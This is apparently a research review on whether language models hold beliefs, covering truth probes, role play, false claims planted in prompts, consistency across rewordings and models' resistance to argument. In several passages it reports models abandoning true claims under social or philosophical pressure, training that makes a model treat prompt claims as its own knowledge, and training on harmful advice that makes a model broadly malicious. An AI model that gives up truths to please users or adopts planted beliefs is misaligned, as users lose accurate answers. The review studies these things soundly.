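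When the researchers asked Llama for its name, birthplace and occupation, it always answered as the character it had been prompted to play. They then applied a probe that they had trained on 1,600 ordinary true and false statements. For all fifteen characters, the character's mistaken beliefs scored slightly higher than other falsehoods, but the scores stayed close to those of the other falsehoods and on the false side. The prompt changed what Llama said much more than it changed the probe's reading.

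Some training did little more than prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a copy of Llama for each character on 300 answers in that character's voice. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this raised the score of the character's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers also had these models assert a claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models maintained the character's mistaken beliefs 14% of the time, and true statements that the character would also have accepted 65% of the time. A general tendency to give way when challenged can't explain that difference. The models often took back the false claim while still talking like the character, as an actor playing Darwin might if someone in the audience asked whether the aether was real.

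Other kinds of training had larger effects. One method, which trained models on a written account of the character's outlook and on their own reflections in that role, raised the probe's reading by 0.12. The models then defended the character's mistaken beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change came from training on harmful medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general. This raised the probe's reading for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, although none of the advice was about history. So the probe can register a change when there is one, which makes the small effect of the character prompts more informative.

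The probe is an imperfect measure of belief because, as Sturgeon and colleagues accept, it may respond partly to how likely or coherent a statement sounds. But its scores had some connection with behavior. The models trained on the 300 answers defended about 7% of statements with a fairly low score and 27% of those with a fairly high one.

### A false claim in the prompt

A description of Darwin contains no argument that the aether exists. When Slocum and colleagues put persuasive arguments for the false claims in their prompts, their probe usually classified those claims as true. Sutradhar and Roger tried something in between, a single sentence that states a false claim as fact without giving reasons, for example that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995.

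To see how the model processed these sentences, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activity into words. It estimates how the remaining layers would usually transform the activity, and uses that estimate to rank the words the activity points toward. They took the ten highest-ranked words in each middle layer and counted how many were on a list of fifty English and Chinese words for falsehood and confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

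In the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the average count just after a false claim was 0.53, against 0.007 after a true one, so the model had detected a problem with the claim before the user asked a question. After a user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model kept asserting it in only 0.6% of conversations. If this model goes along with a false claim in its prompt, the best explanation is that it is following instructions.

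Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to treat such claims as its own knowledge. Each training document began with a claim inside a special tag, followed by text in which the claim was true. They trained the model to predict only the text after the tag. Because the claims varied between documents, the model could predict better by learning the general rule that whatever the tag contains is true in the text that follows.

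They tested this with claims that had never appeared in training, and measured the belief rate, which is the share of answers that used the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, it was 9% for the unmodified model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When asked how old Apple was, one trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered Gates founding the company in 1995, and worked out the age from that. The lens counts no longer differed much between false claims in the tag (0.013) and true ones (0.010). The trained model kept asserting the claim through both challenges in 47% of conversations. This rose to 55% after a second round of training that rewarded it for using the claim without mentioning the prompt.

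Holding out in about half of conversations is still rather weak, and models trained on documents about one particular claim did better under the same challenges. The lens also has limits:

- It can only find doubts that take the form of the listed words.
- The training made the model less likely to register falsehood in general. For false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 to about 0.3.
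- Before the second round of training, the counts didn't predict which claims the model would give up when challenged. They separated the trained model from the original much better than they separated one claim from another.

The second round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning its source, so the model could have earned the reward by leaving the prompt out of its answers without believing anything new. The result may also depend on model size. After training, a larger model with 27 billion parameters went along with the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Most of the time, it was evidently still treating the tag as an instruction.

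A model may cite the prompt for a claim without disbelieving it, though. Some claims were about events after the model's training text ended, such as a NASA discovery in 2026, and even the trained models often named their source for these, since they had no other. Citing the prompt is stronger evidence of disbelief when the claim contradicts what the model learned in training.

The same sentence in the same position can therefore produce something like obedience in one model and something closer to belief in another, depending on how each was trained to treat its prompt. People also trust some sources more than others, but they would stop trusting an encyclopedia that placed New York City in the Himalayas and called it the capital of Canada, one of the claims Sutradhar and Roger used. The trained model also accepted such absurd claims less readily, but training rewarded it for accepting them,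 so its trust in the tag doesn't depend on whether the tag has been reliable.

### Signs of truth that change during a conversation

The unmodified models discussed so far seem to keep a steady underlying view even when they say something else on request. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found cases that don't fit this picture, described in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They first told Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, that it was opposite day, as in the children's game, and showed it two reversed answers. Its accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 99% to 12%, as it should have under the rules of the game. But a truth probe they had trained on ordinary questions also flipped, scoring the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

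Gemma presumably hadn't come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one. So the researchers trained a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, to find a signal that followed the truth in both.

They measured this signal with a margin. For each yes-or-no question *q*, let *a*⁺ be the factual answer, *a*⁻ the other answer, and *φ* the score that the probe gives to an answer:

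margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum covers all the questions on a topic. The margin is positive if the factual answers score higher overall, and negative if the false ones do.

The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the margin for questions related to the conversation was negative, even with the improved probe. Gemma had answered 78% of these questions correctly before the conversation and answered none correctly after it. On general science, the margin stayed positive and Gemma still answered 95% correctly. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, although the correct answers to those questions are more open to dispute.

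Lampinen and colleagues had inserted Gemma's side of both conversations rather than letting Gemma write it. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness, the results were much the same. The size of the model mattered, since a version with 4 billion weights showed little change.

The researchers think Gemma was more likely playing a role than briefly believing in its own divinity. In another script, two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, and the probe's reading switched back and forth with the side Gemma was speaking for. People don't usually change their minds each time the other side of a debate speaks. Clearly labelled fiction had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. So it seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as someone who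 believes the false content, not merely whether that content is in the context.

But Llama also spoke as someone else when it played Darwin, and there the probe's reading changed only slightly. The results may differ because Gemma's side of the conversation already contained strange claims about the subject of the questions, whereas the description of Darwin didn't make Llama assert anything about the aether. The length of the conversation is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues put up to 32 questions and answers about a character's life before their test statements, and this had little effect. However, the two teams used different models and probes, and nobody has yet varied these things one at a time.

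If Lampinen and colleagues are right, a probe may sometimes detect what is true according to the character who is speaking. This would weaken the case that a model believes whatever a probe classifies as true, including some of the evidence on retrained models. It would equally weaken the claim that a model always retains accurate beliefs when it says something false. For someone who thinks of belief as a pattern of dispositions, a view that lasted only one conversation could still be a belief if it guided what the model did there. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and couldn't confirm that Gemma used this signal to produce its answers, so their results don't establish that it had even a temporary belief of this kind.

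### The same question in other words

Early tests of rewording gave mixed results. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues studied how models answered the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire about political views. The answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the statements, and also when they let the models reply freely instead of choosing an option. The same year, Jared Moore and colleagues used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, between multiple-choice and open answers, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were less consistent about controversial topics such as euthanasia than about uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

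These models are now old, but even with newer ones, counting changed answers wouldn't show why the answers changed. Rewording a question might change the model's estimate of what is true, or it might lead the model to turn the same estimate into a different answer. Similarly, a person who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain might take an umbrella but refuse to bet on rain. Their estimate is the same in both cases, but they want more certainty before risking money.

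Smolin and Wilder designed their test to separate a change in what a model takes to be true from a change in what it says. They used 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen separate questions about every case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

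Many of the decisions were the same problem in different terms. A model might be told to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above one in three, told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. In all three versions, someone who wants the best average result should say yes when the chance of disease is above one in three.

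The degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred is a number *z* between 0 and 1, which they assumed lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. For each type of decision, they also estimated a threshold *t*, at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a number *b* for how sharply its choices depend on *z*. We can write their formula in terms of odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

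odds of saying yes = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>

Suppose *t* is one third, so its odds are 1/2, and *b* is 3. If the model's degree of belief is 50%, with odds of 1, the odds of a yes are 2³ = 8, or a probability of 89%. If its degree of belief is 20%, with odds of 1/4, the odds of a yes are (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 11%. An observer can also infer *z* from the answers a model has given and use it to predict answers they haven't seen.

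To test this, Smolin and Wilder hid all the decisions and predicted them from the answers about probability, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models, such as Google's small Gemma 3 4B, were much harder to predict. For the best models, the method also worked well when tested on one way of framing the decision and one of the three subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Allowing for a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

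The best models could also report this degree of belief fairly directly. The probability they gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers together.

Weaker models' answers did depend on wording. Like the person with the umbrella, these models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in other terms. This difference had largely disappeared in the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Even the weaker models' answers partly followed a single underlying probability estimate, so some of their apparent inconsistency came from how they turned that estimate into an answer.

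These results apply best to questions with a yes-or-no answer that the model can estimate. They do not show that the same models have a settled view of euthanasia. A sceptic could also accept every result and still deny that a number which predicts behavior is a belief, although an interpretationist such as Dennett would find this harder to deny.

Greater capability doesn't improve every kind of consistency either. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's view stayed consistent as its context grew longer. Every option in its multiple-choice questions was correct, so a model couldn't do well just by being better at the task. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but it also led to more logical errors.

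A model's answers can differ even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times from the same starting text, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two copies of a model with the same weights and prompt could therefore reach different degrees of belief because they had reasoned differently. One copy's answers usually helped to predict another's, but a copy's own earlier answers generally predicted its answers better.

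## If answers differ between conversations, who or what has the belief?

If two people reached different degrees of belief, as Smolin and Wilder's copies of one model did, we would say they disagreed, without doubting that each believed something. The argument from instability assumes that the conflicting answers come from a single believer, so it depends on what we count as a single believer.

Suppose Nadia and Omar each open a new conversation with the same chatbot and ask whether it is wrong to tell a dying man that his estranged son is on his way when the son isn't coming. Nadia asks only that, and the chatbot answers that the lie is wrong. Omar first mentions that he told his own father this lie last month, and the chatbot answers that it isn't wrong. Omar's having told the lie has no bearing on whether it is wrong, so the answers differ for no good reason. A sceptic would conclude that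 the chatbot has no belief about the lie.

### Weights, hardware and conversations

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several things that might have a language model's beliefs, if anything does. One is the model itself, meaning the weights and the calculation they define. Nadia and Omar used the same weights, so on this view the sceptic is right that one believer gave both answers. But Omar's prompt didn't change the weights, so it can't have changed the model's mind. Either the model has no belief about the lie, or at least one of the answers didn't express that belief.

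In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the believer is not the model itself. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to seems to, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. A sceptic would accept the last point but conclude from it that there is no believer at all.

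Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which people have even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active in their minds at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights store the dispositional kind of representation and its activations carry the occurrent kind. On Helton's theory, what the weights store after training wouldn't count as belief, because evidence no longer changes it. But evidence in a prompt does change the activations, so a running model could still have occurrent beliefs. This answers the objection that fixed weights rule out belief, but it also means that Nadia's conversation and Omar's could involve different beliefs.

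The hardware is a poor candidate for what has the belief. A company may process one of a conversation's replies in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. If we counted each chip as a believer, strangers' conversations could share one believer, while a single conversation could have several. The remaining candidates are the conversation and the character that the model produces in it.

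### Role play without a view of its own

Shanahan warned about the word "believes" in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot's conversation as role play. As Beckmann and Butlin describe this account, a model can play a huge range of characters, such as a knowledgeable doctor or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, and plays whichever suits the text so far. On this account, the model is very unlike an individual person, and each character lasts only as long as the model plays it.

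On this account, a prompt would change who is speaking. Nadia heard from a strict adviser and Omar from a consoling one, and the model itself would have no view about the lie. It wouldn't have changed its mind or been insincere, just as an actor who plays Macbeth on Monday and Macduff on Tuesday hasn't changed their mind about murder. The actor differs from the model in having their own opinion about murder.

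The view that a model only plays characters doesn't support the sceptics' argument from changeable answers, though it seems to support their conclusion. If role play is why the model lacks beliefs, it would still lack them if it always played the same character and nobody could change its answers. A commenter on pauldfr's blog objects that people talk of role play because they are looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model, when they should look for an agent in each conversation.

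Some of the characters are also less fleeting than the theatrical picture suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models answer questions as 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each character. Gemma 2 27B represents each token with over 4,000 numbers, but four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between its characters. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons.

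Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish stable characters, which can return without anyone asking for them, from passing roles. The helpful assistant is a stable character and Darwin is a passing role. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing Darwin hardly changed a truth probe's output. Nobody asked the chatbot to play a role for Nadia or Omar, so they probably both talked to the assistant. We therefore can't explain the two answers just by saying that it was acting.

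### Two agents, or one that wants to please?

Goldstein and Levinstein take instability seriously because we recognize a goal when someone pursues it by different means in different circumstances. If a small change of wording changes what a model seems to be pursuing, we no longer see that pattern. They offer two replies but think both need more work.

One reply is that every session produces a new agent. If you ask a model for poetry one day and start a game of chess with it the next, the agent playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. On this view, the agents that answered Nadia and Omar disagree, but Omar's prompt helped create the agent that answered him, so it didn't change anyone's mind.

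The reply works better for chess than for the lie, because a wish to win can explain forty moves, while a belief that the lie is acceptable has only Omar's one answer to explain. Attributing that belief to an agent in his conversation adds nothing unless it also explains something else, such as how the chatbot helps Omar write to his sister about their father's last days. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that each session starts afresh, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up, and that users supply most of the goals. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow tendencies that shift with the prompt, not an ability to weigh moral norms against each other.

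The other reply is that the answers come from one stable believer that wants to please its users. On this view, the chatbot told Omar that the lie was all right because he would like to hear that. Changing the prompt would then change only what the believer found useful to say, and the different answers would be evidence of insincerity.

Even if this is correct, the chatbot may have no belief about the question Nadia and Omar asked. A dinner guest who tells every host that their lasagne is the best in town is insincere, whether the guest secretly prefers one of them or has never thought about it. Goldstein and Levinstein speak of lying, which requires a hidden opinion that contradicts at least one of the answers. But a wish to please requires only beliefs about what users want to hear. This reply could therefore show that the model has some beliefs, but not that it has one about Nadia and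 Omar's question.

For factual claims, the Darwin experiment gives some evidence of a hidden estimate, but for values there is evidence against one. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a signal in a model's activity that tracked how much it favored a task. In the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil character, the signal became strong for phishing, so it followed the current character's preferences. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar for truth in a few long conversations. If moral opinions work in the same way, there may be no steady opinion that the answer to Nadia or the answer to Omar could misrepresent.

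### A believer tied to one conversation

Chalmers avoids claiming that chatbots have real beliefs by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term and doesn't say that meeting it is enough for belief. Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which quasi-believes that an apartment has a certain shape if it has a map of it. So a sceptic can accept that chatbots have quasi-beliefs without accepting that they have real beliefs, and we can still ask what has the quasi-beliefs.

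Chalmers answers that a thread has the belief. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far, and this works roughly like memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but the shopper has one cart, which is real enough to hold their order. Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some people have two separate selves, one at work and one at home.

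The threads that answered Nadia and Omar share no memory, so on this view they are two quasi-believers who disagree. Suppose Nadia then adds that she once told a dying relative the same lie, and the chatbot replies that the lie wasn't wrong after all. The thread is the same, so this is one quasi-believer changing its mind, perhaps for a bad reason. The same sentence can therefore lead to a different quasi-believer if someone types it at the start of a new conversation, and to a change of mind if they type it partway through an existing one.

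Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs explain little if a single prompt can reverse them. A model's moral quasi-beliefs reverse at once if it is told to act as a villain, and to Congdon this looks more like predicting what text fits the context than like psychology. Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough for quasi-beliefs, and that a model can lack them on topics where its behavior is too inconsistent. A chatbot might then quasi-believe that Paris is in France and that torture is wrong, but have no quasi-belief about comforting the dying with lies. Converse similarly treated survey respondents as lacking attitudes on topics where their answers were too inconsistent.

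Beckmann and Butlin would sometimes divide a conversation further, because of what happens inside the model. When a model processes a token, the program saves some of the results and uses them in the calculations for later tokens. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. These links can carry something like an intention. For example, when Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, which ended in "a starving rabbit".

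Another model can't use these saved results. If the company switched models partway through the line, the new one would have to reread the text and form its own plan, and it might end the line on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would involve two minds, one after the other. Chalmers counts only one, because the new model takes over the conversation. If the chatbot reversed its answer to Nadia just after such a switch, Chalmers would say that it had changed its mind, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a different speaker had answered her.

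### Can a character have a mind?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation in the way these views require. Each reply is a separate event, perhaps in a different data center, and Birch thinks only the written record connects them. Birch compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at every appointment, with each doctor reading the last one's notes. A model might have momentary mental states while it processes text, but users who feel that someone has been with them throughout are under an illusion. If Birch is right, no lasting believer held a view about the lie in either conversation, so a reversal can't be a change of mind.

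*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the doctors differ in far more than the notes. The cases would be parallel only if every doctor had the same brain and the same history of experiences, and then it would be much less obvious that the patient has lost their doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, agree, but they object mainly to where Birch looks for the mind. They think the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each try to predict the other. It can survive a change of hardware, or even of model, if the new model can continue the character well enough.

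Keeling and Street's argument rests on interpretationism, the view that a character has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation better than other manageable explanations do. But this seems to give minds to characters in games as well. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, and her friend Callum can predict what she will do next from the queen's love of order. Keeling and Street reply that the queen has no mind of her own, because Roberta's beliefs and wishes explain the same moves without a second mind, and also explain what happens when Roberta stops playing to argue about the rules.

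They think a chatbot's character is different because there is no Roberta behind it. They cite early findings that outside a chat, a model trained as an assistant behaves much like one that has only been pretrained, and produces text that makes little psychological sense. The user also doesn't simply imagine the character, the way the castaway Chuck imagines Wilson, the volleyball he befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, they would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking. But two people who read Omar's conversation could each predict what the chatbot would say next and find out who was right.

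Keeling and Street therefore can't easily accept that there is one stable believer that wants to please everyone, because that believer would be a Roberta. If researchers found such a believer behind all of a model's characters, the argument about the queen would count against the characters having minds. On the evidence so far, Keeling and Street have the better case about values, but a hidden estimate of what is true would give their opponents a basis for their argument.

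On Keeling and Street's view, Nadia and Omar met two characters with different opinions. A reversal within one conversation could be a change of opinion or a change of character, depending on how it happens. If Nadia argued for an hour and the character gradually changed its opinion, it would still be the same mind, much as a child grows into an adult with different views. If she pasted in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training) and the chatbot became callous about everything, a new character may have replaced the old one. Keeling and Street also accept that some characters are too thin to have minds. If someone types "You are a pirate", that instruction and the model's tendency to continue text are enough to explain the pirate talk.

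Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that a stable character is one mind wherever it appears. The same assistant would then have answered both Nadia and Omar, believing in one conversation that the lie is wrong and in the other that it isn't. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference. This explanation works well if one user tells the assistant about a recent event and another gives it an equally credible report that contradicts the first. It works less well for the lie, since Omar's story gave the assistant no reason to judge the lie differently. If the assistant is one mind across conversations, the sceptic can again complain that it contradicts itself.

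### What if every prompt makes a new believer?

Dividing a model into many believers can excuse any inconsistency in its answers. Someone could say that each shake of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random, creates a new agent with a firm opinion. The toy's answers would then never conflict, because each agent gives only one. Nobody defended Converse's respondents by suggesting that they were different people when they were interviewed again two years later. Congdon, for other reasons, proposes a very fine division, which ties threads, if they exist at all, to single tokens. A believer that lasted for one token couldn't contradict itself or show that it believed anything.

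According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman want to attribute beliefs to things that we can predict from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. For example, suppose researchers ask the same ten yes-or-no questions in each of twenty conversations, which gives 200 answers. If they treat each conversation as a separate believer with ten opinions, they need 200 opinions to account for 200 answers and have explained nothing. If two characters account for all the answers, the researchers need only 20 opinions and 20 labels to record which character appeared in each conversation, or 40 items in all. Treating each conversation as a separate believer would do as well if two opinions in each were enough to predict the other eight answers.

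So anyone who defends the view that there are many believers has to show that an opinion given in one conversation predicts other answers in that conversation. After Omar gets his answer, researchers could ask the model whether a nurse should correct the story, whether the man's daughter may tell it too, and what to write on a card for the family. Independent readers who had seen only the first answer could try to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging for this view, since a copy's earlier answers generally predicted its later ones better than another copy's answers did. However, their questions were about probabilities and decisions, not ethics.

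The defender also needs a way to tell one believer from another that doesn't depend on whether their answers agree. A shared memory or a stable pattern of activity could mark the boundary. Beckmann and Butlin tried something like this with Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation that had led the model to describe itself as conscious. They kept the text the same but shifted the saved results from the model's own turns back toward the assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. This small experiment covered only one conversation, but it shows that researchers can identify a character by something other than its opinions. If the activity in Nadia's and Omar's conversations showed the same assistant, a change of character could not explain the two answers.

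We could test whether the chatbot is trying to please by removing the clue about what the user wants. Omar could say that a neighbor told the lie, without hinting that he approves. If the chatbot now usually gave the answer it gave Nadia, and switched only when it could tell what the user hoped to hear, one believer trying to please would explain the pattern better than many sincere ones. But suppose the chatbot told Omar that the lie was fine, then wrote a card saying that nobody should ever deceive the dying, and changed its answer again when he rephrased the question. A new agent for each conversation couldn't explain changes within a single conversation, and the sceptic would be right that none of these agents had a belief about the lie.

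## Do models keep their position under argument and social pressure?

When a chatbot changes its answer during a single argument, it is harder to claim that the two answers came from different believers. But people also change their minds in arguments, so sceptics about model beliefs would have a stronger case if models gave up beliefs that people rarely lose that way.

### Webs and hinges

A core belief is one that many others depend on, so giving it up would force widespread changes. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web. Beliefs near the edge, such as that a friend still lives in Germany, are easy to replace because few others depend on them. Simple arithmetic is near the center, connected to so many other beliefs that people would normally change almost anything else first. Quine thought people could give up even these central beliefs if the rest of the web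 required it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some convictions don't rest on evidence. Someone who doubted that they had hands couldn't settle the matter by looking, because they would have no more reason to trust their eyes than to believe they had hands. People can investigate some things only if they take others for granted, so Wittgenstein compared these convictions to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn.

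In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) distinguish how central a belief is from how certain it is. A person may be completely sure they had toast for breakfast but have little else to revise if they were wrong. A detective may be only fairly sure that a witness is honest and still have built a whole case on it. Sokol and colleagues treat hinges as the most central beliefs, which help determine what counts as evidence for anything else.

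They expect a core belief to survive an objection that the believer can't answer. Someone who can't find the mistake in Zeno's argument that nothing can move will still believe that things move, and be confident that the argument contains a mistake. Likewise, if a user gets a model to make several concessions that together imply that 2 + 2 isn't 4, the model should take back a concession and maintain that 2 + 2 is 4.

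### Talking models out of arithmetic

Sokol and colleagues tested this with five claims: that the Earth is round, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose claims that seemed to support many others, though they admit that the one about Madrid is less central than the rest. They tried to talk eight models out of these claims, and then tried again with eight successors. The first group, available in October 2025, included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. The second, from February 2026, included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

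Each conversation began with the model rejecting a false statement about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. The user then made up to twenty different challenges of four kinds. Some questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything, and some appealed to friendship and trust. Others used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticized its way of arguing. None gave any evidence about whether the statement was true.

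The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted the model as capitulating if, in any run, it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment about the true one. It didn't count as capitulating if it said it couldn't be certain but still affirmed the true statement.

All sixteen models gave up their position. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship moved all of them. Some of the February models resisted these appeals even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they were vulnerable to philosophical scepticism. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, treated this as a reason to doubt particular facts, and then withdrew the claim. The most resistant models gave in once the user started criticizing how they argued.

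Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as a claim to defend with reasons, and gave it up when they had no reasons left. The researchers expect people to admit that the argument is hard to answer and keep the belief anyway, but no model did this.

This result is striking, but the test was very demanding. Failing one of five conversations counted the same as failing all five, and the study reports no failure rates. It also groups suspending judgment with endorsing the falsehood, although the two are very different. A student who has just read Descartes may say she can't know that 2 + 2 = 4 but still rely on it when she counts her change. The paper is also inconsistent about whether conversations stopped when the model first gave in or ran for all twenty turns. If they ran for all twenty, a model could have returned to the truth later.

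The researchers recorded only the models' answers. Wittgenstein thought that hinges show themselves mainly in what people do, so it would have been useful to ask a model that had renounced arithmetic to add up a restaurant bill. After giving in, GPT-4o described in some detail how the horizon and the sun would work on a flat Earth. This shows that it could reason from the claim, but Sokol and colleagues accept that someone merely supposing the Earth is flat could do that too.

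The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would hold out against twenty rounds of the same pressure. It also didn't test peripheral claims, such as the population of a small town. To show that arithmetic isn't a core belief for a model, researchers would need to find that it is no harder to dislodge than claims of that kind. The study shows that the claims it tested weren't immune to pressure, which is weaker than showing that the models had no core beliefs.

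### How well does a belief fit with the others?

A model may be equally confident of two claims and still hold one more securely. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a conflicting claim.

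Their measure adapts a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a stable belief stays probable whatever else the believer assumes, provided they haven't already rejected the assumption. For a claim *P* that the model believes, the stability *γ* is

*γ*(*P*) = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (number of all claims *x*)

Here *x* is any other claim in the test that the model believes or leaves open, Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* assuming *x*, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If there are 500 such claims and Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above *t* for 440 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

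Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" in twelve open models from 2024 and 2025. Stability averaged about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so the two measures differ.

The researchers tested whether stability predicted behavior by pairing claims that a model believed about equally strongly but that differed in stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true, disagreed with its answer three times, and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed. The less stable claims moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely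 above zero in just 11 of the 36 combinations. Stability therefore predicted movement only weakly. The measure also counted movement in either direction, so some of the movement came from models becoming more confident in their original answers.

Stability in this sense differs slightly from centrality. The belief that Surat is in India may survive almost any assumption about other cities because so few other beliefs are connected to it. To measure centrality, researchers would instead have to assume that a claim is false and count how many other beliefs change.

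### Debate, persuasion and long reading

Geng and colleagues tested kinds of pressure that are more ordinary than trying to talk a chatbot out of arithmetic. Models debated each other, or one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Models also read long political texts or did their own research on the web. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model changed its stated position, followed by the percentage in which it changed its behavior. The persuasion results are for a persuader that relied on facts.

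| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
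| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The first two columns (debate and persuasion) covered moral dilemmas and safety, while the last two (reading and research) covered politics, so they aren't directly comparable. Half of the debate and persuasion questions were requests that one model would grant and another would refuse as unsafe. A model that switches between granting and refusing such a request may have changed its policy more than its view of the world.

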